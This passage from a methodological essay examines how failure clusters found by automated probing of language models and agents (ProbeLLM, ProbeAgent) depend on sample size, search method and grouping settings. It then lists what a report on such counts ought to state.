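Group sizes also depend on where the search looked. If it had stayed near the missing save and brought that group from 70 failures to 370, with the other three unchanged, the effective number would drop from 1.9 to about 1.2, even though the agent's weaknesses would be the same. An effective number can show how concentrated an agent's failures are in practice if the tasks were chosen at random, but after an adaptive search it partly reflects how long the search stayed near failures it had already found.

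The formula doesn't account for severity. An agent that fails to save a file 99 times and deletes a customer's database once has an effective number of 1.02. The effective number is best reported next to the ordinary total.

### More failures produce more clusters

ProbeLLM is a good test of whether analysts can compare models by their number of failure clusters. Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models and found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. They conclude that models with higher error rates tend to have more diverse failures, and that the cluster count is meaningful rather than an artefact of the method.

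But each model had the same number of tests, 100 for each of five benchmarks, so a model with a higher error rate contributed more failures to the clustering. More failures tend to produce more clusters, even if their variety stays the same.

In an invented example, two models have the same mixture of failures, in which one common error accounts for 80% and 20 rare errors account for 1% each. A sample of 50 failures from the first model will contain about 8 of the 20 rare errors on average, since 20 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 7.9. A sample of 200 from the second will contain about 17. The second model therefore seems to have about twice as many weaknesses, although both have the same ones. Clustering strengthens this effect because HDBSCAN requires several similar failures to form a cluster.

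The published figures for four of the models allow a rough check:

| Model | Average error rate | Failures in 500 tests | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek and nearly twice as many failures, so the two had the same number of clusters per failure. The correlation of 0.864 is therefore what one would expect if failures were about equally varied in every model, so it is not much evidence that weaker models fail in more diverse ways.

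The same objection applies to comparisons between model generations. GPT-3.5 had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had 5, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that newer models are eliminating entire categories of error. At 100 tests per benchmark, GPT-3.5 would have had about 300 failures and GPT-5.2 about 114. That is 5.3 clusters per 100 failures for GPT-3.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is clearly much better, but the cluster counts alone don't show that entire categories of error have disappeared.

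Cluster counts also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2's failures formed 10 clusters instead of 5 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, though its error rate was nearly the same (32% instead of 29%).

Dividing the number of clusters by the number of failures is only a rough correction, since common clusters appear early and new ones then appear more slowly. Ecologists use a better method called rarefaction. To compare DeepSeek with Llama, an analyst would draw 200 failures at random from each, cluster both samples with the same settings and count the clusters. Repeating this many times and averaging the counts would show whether Llama's failures are more varied at equal sample sizes.

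One comparison in the ProbeLLM results happens to involve nearly equal numbers of failures. Llama's failures on existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters with about 241 members in total, while those found by ProbeLLM formed 19 clusters with about 239. The number of failures can't explain this difference, so ProbeLLM does seem to have found a wider range. Some of that range may be in the subjects of the questions rather than the kinds of error, since ProbeLLM embeds the question along with the error.

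Two measures can be strongly correlated and still rank models differently. Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer reached and how many bugs it found. But among pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, the fuzzer that reached more code found fewer bugs in 10% to 15% of programs.

Equal samples also matter when comparing agents. In ProbeAgent's searches, GLM-5 had 35 groups of failures and its successor GLM-5.2 had 6, but the searches had found 72 failures for GLM-5 and only 11 for GLM-5.2. On 18 matched trials for each agent, their failure rates didn't differ significantly (p = 0.45). Eighteen trials are too few to show that the models are equally good, but they allow a fairer comparison than the group counts do.

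Analysts can compare how varied agents' failures are by examining 200 failures from each agent. If they instead give each agent the same 200 tasks, they learn how many kinds of failure a user of each agent would meet, and the better agent will usually show fewer kinds simply because it fails less often. Analysts should state which comparison they are making.

### What to report with a count

Each of these choices can change a count severalfold, so a number such as 565 means little on its own. ProbeAgent's published results contain most of what a reader needs to interpret it:

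| What to state | ProbeAgent's collection of 1,244 failures |
|---|---|
| When two failures are the same | They have the same mechanism, according to a language model that compares explanations |
| How finely the method divides them | A similarity margin of 0.02 |
| Which faults were excluded | Tests that failed validation; in a related set of 940 failures, 5% were still harness or format problems |
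| Whether the errors recur | 161 groups have a linked sibling test, and 33 of these have the verdict "agent behaviour" |
| How large the groups are | 361 have one failure, 204 have more, and the largest has 15 |
| How much the total depends on the settings | A margin of 0.05 gives 659 groups |
| How the failures were collected | One adaptive search for each of 22 agents |

A developer who wants one repair per group can use the first two entries to judge whether the groups are too broad or too narrow, for example by trying a narrow fix on a few of them. The Good-Turing estimate, Chao1 and the effective number all require the group sizes. Huang and colleagues don't say how many groups have exactly two failures, so Chao1 can't be calculated for their collection.

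Recurrence makes the largest difference to the count. Only 33 of the 565 groups have a sibling-test verdict that the error recurs. Even that may be too many, because Huang and colleagues link each test to the environment where the original failure occurred, so one test's verdict can count for several groups. But some of the groups without a linked test surely contain real weaknesses.

A developer looking for leads might start with all 565 groups, but the evidence supports at most 33 established weaknesses, spread over 22 agents.

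A report on a single agent could give the same information in a few lines. For the first analyst's 100 failures, it might read: "After we removed 12 failures caused by faulty tests, 100 failures remained from a random sample of office tasks. We grouped them by the narrowest prompt change that prevented them, which gave 20 groups. Twelve groups had at least two failures, and the errors in seven of those recurred on new tasks. A stricter grouping gave 60 groups." Reports are most likely to omit the last sentence, but without it readers can't know that a stricter grouping of the same failures gives 60 groups instead of 20.
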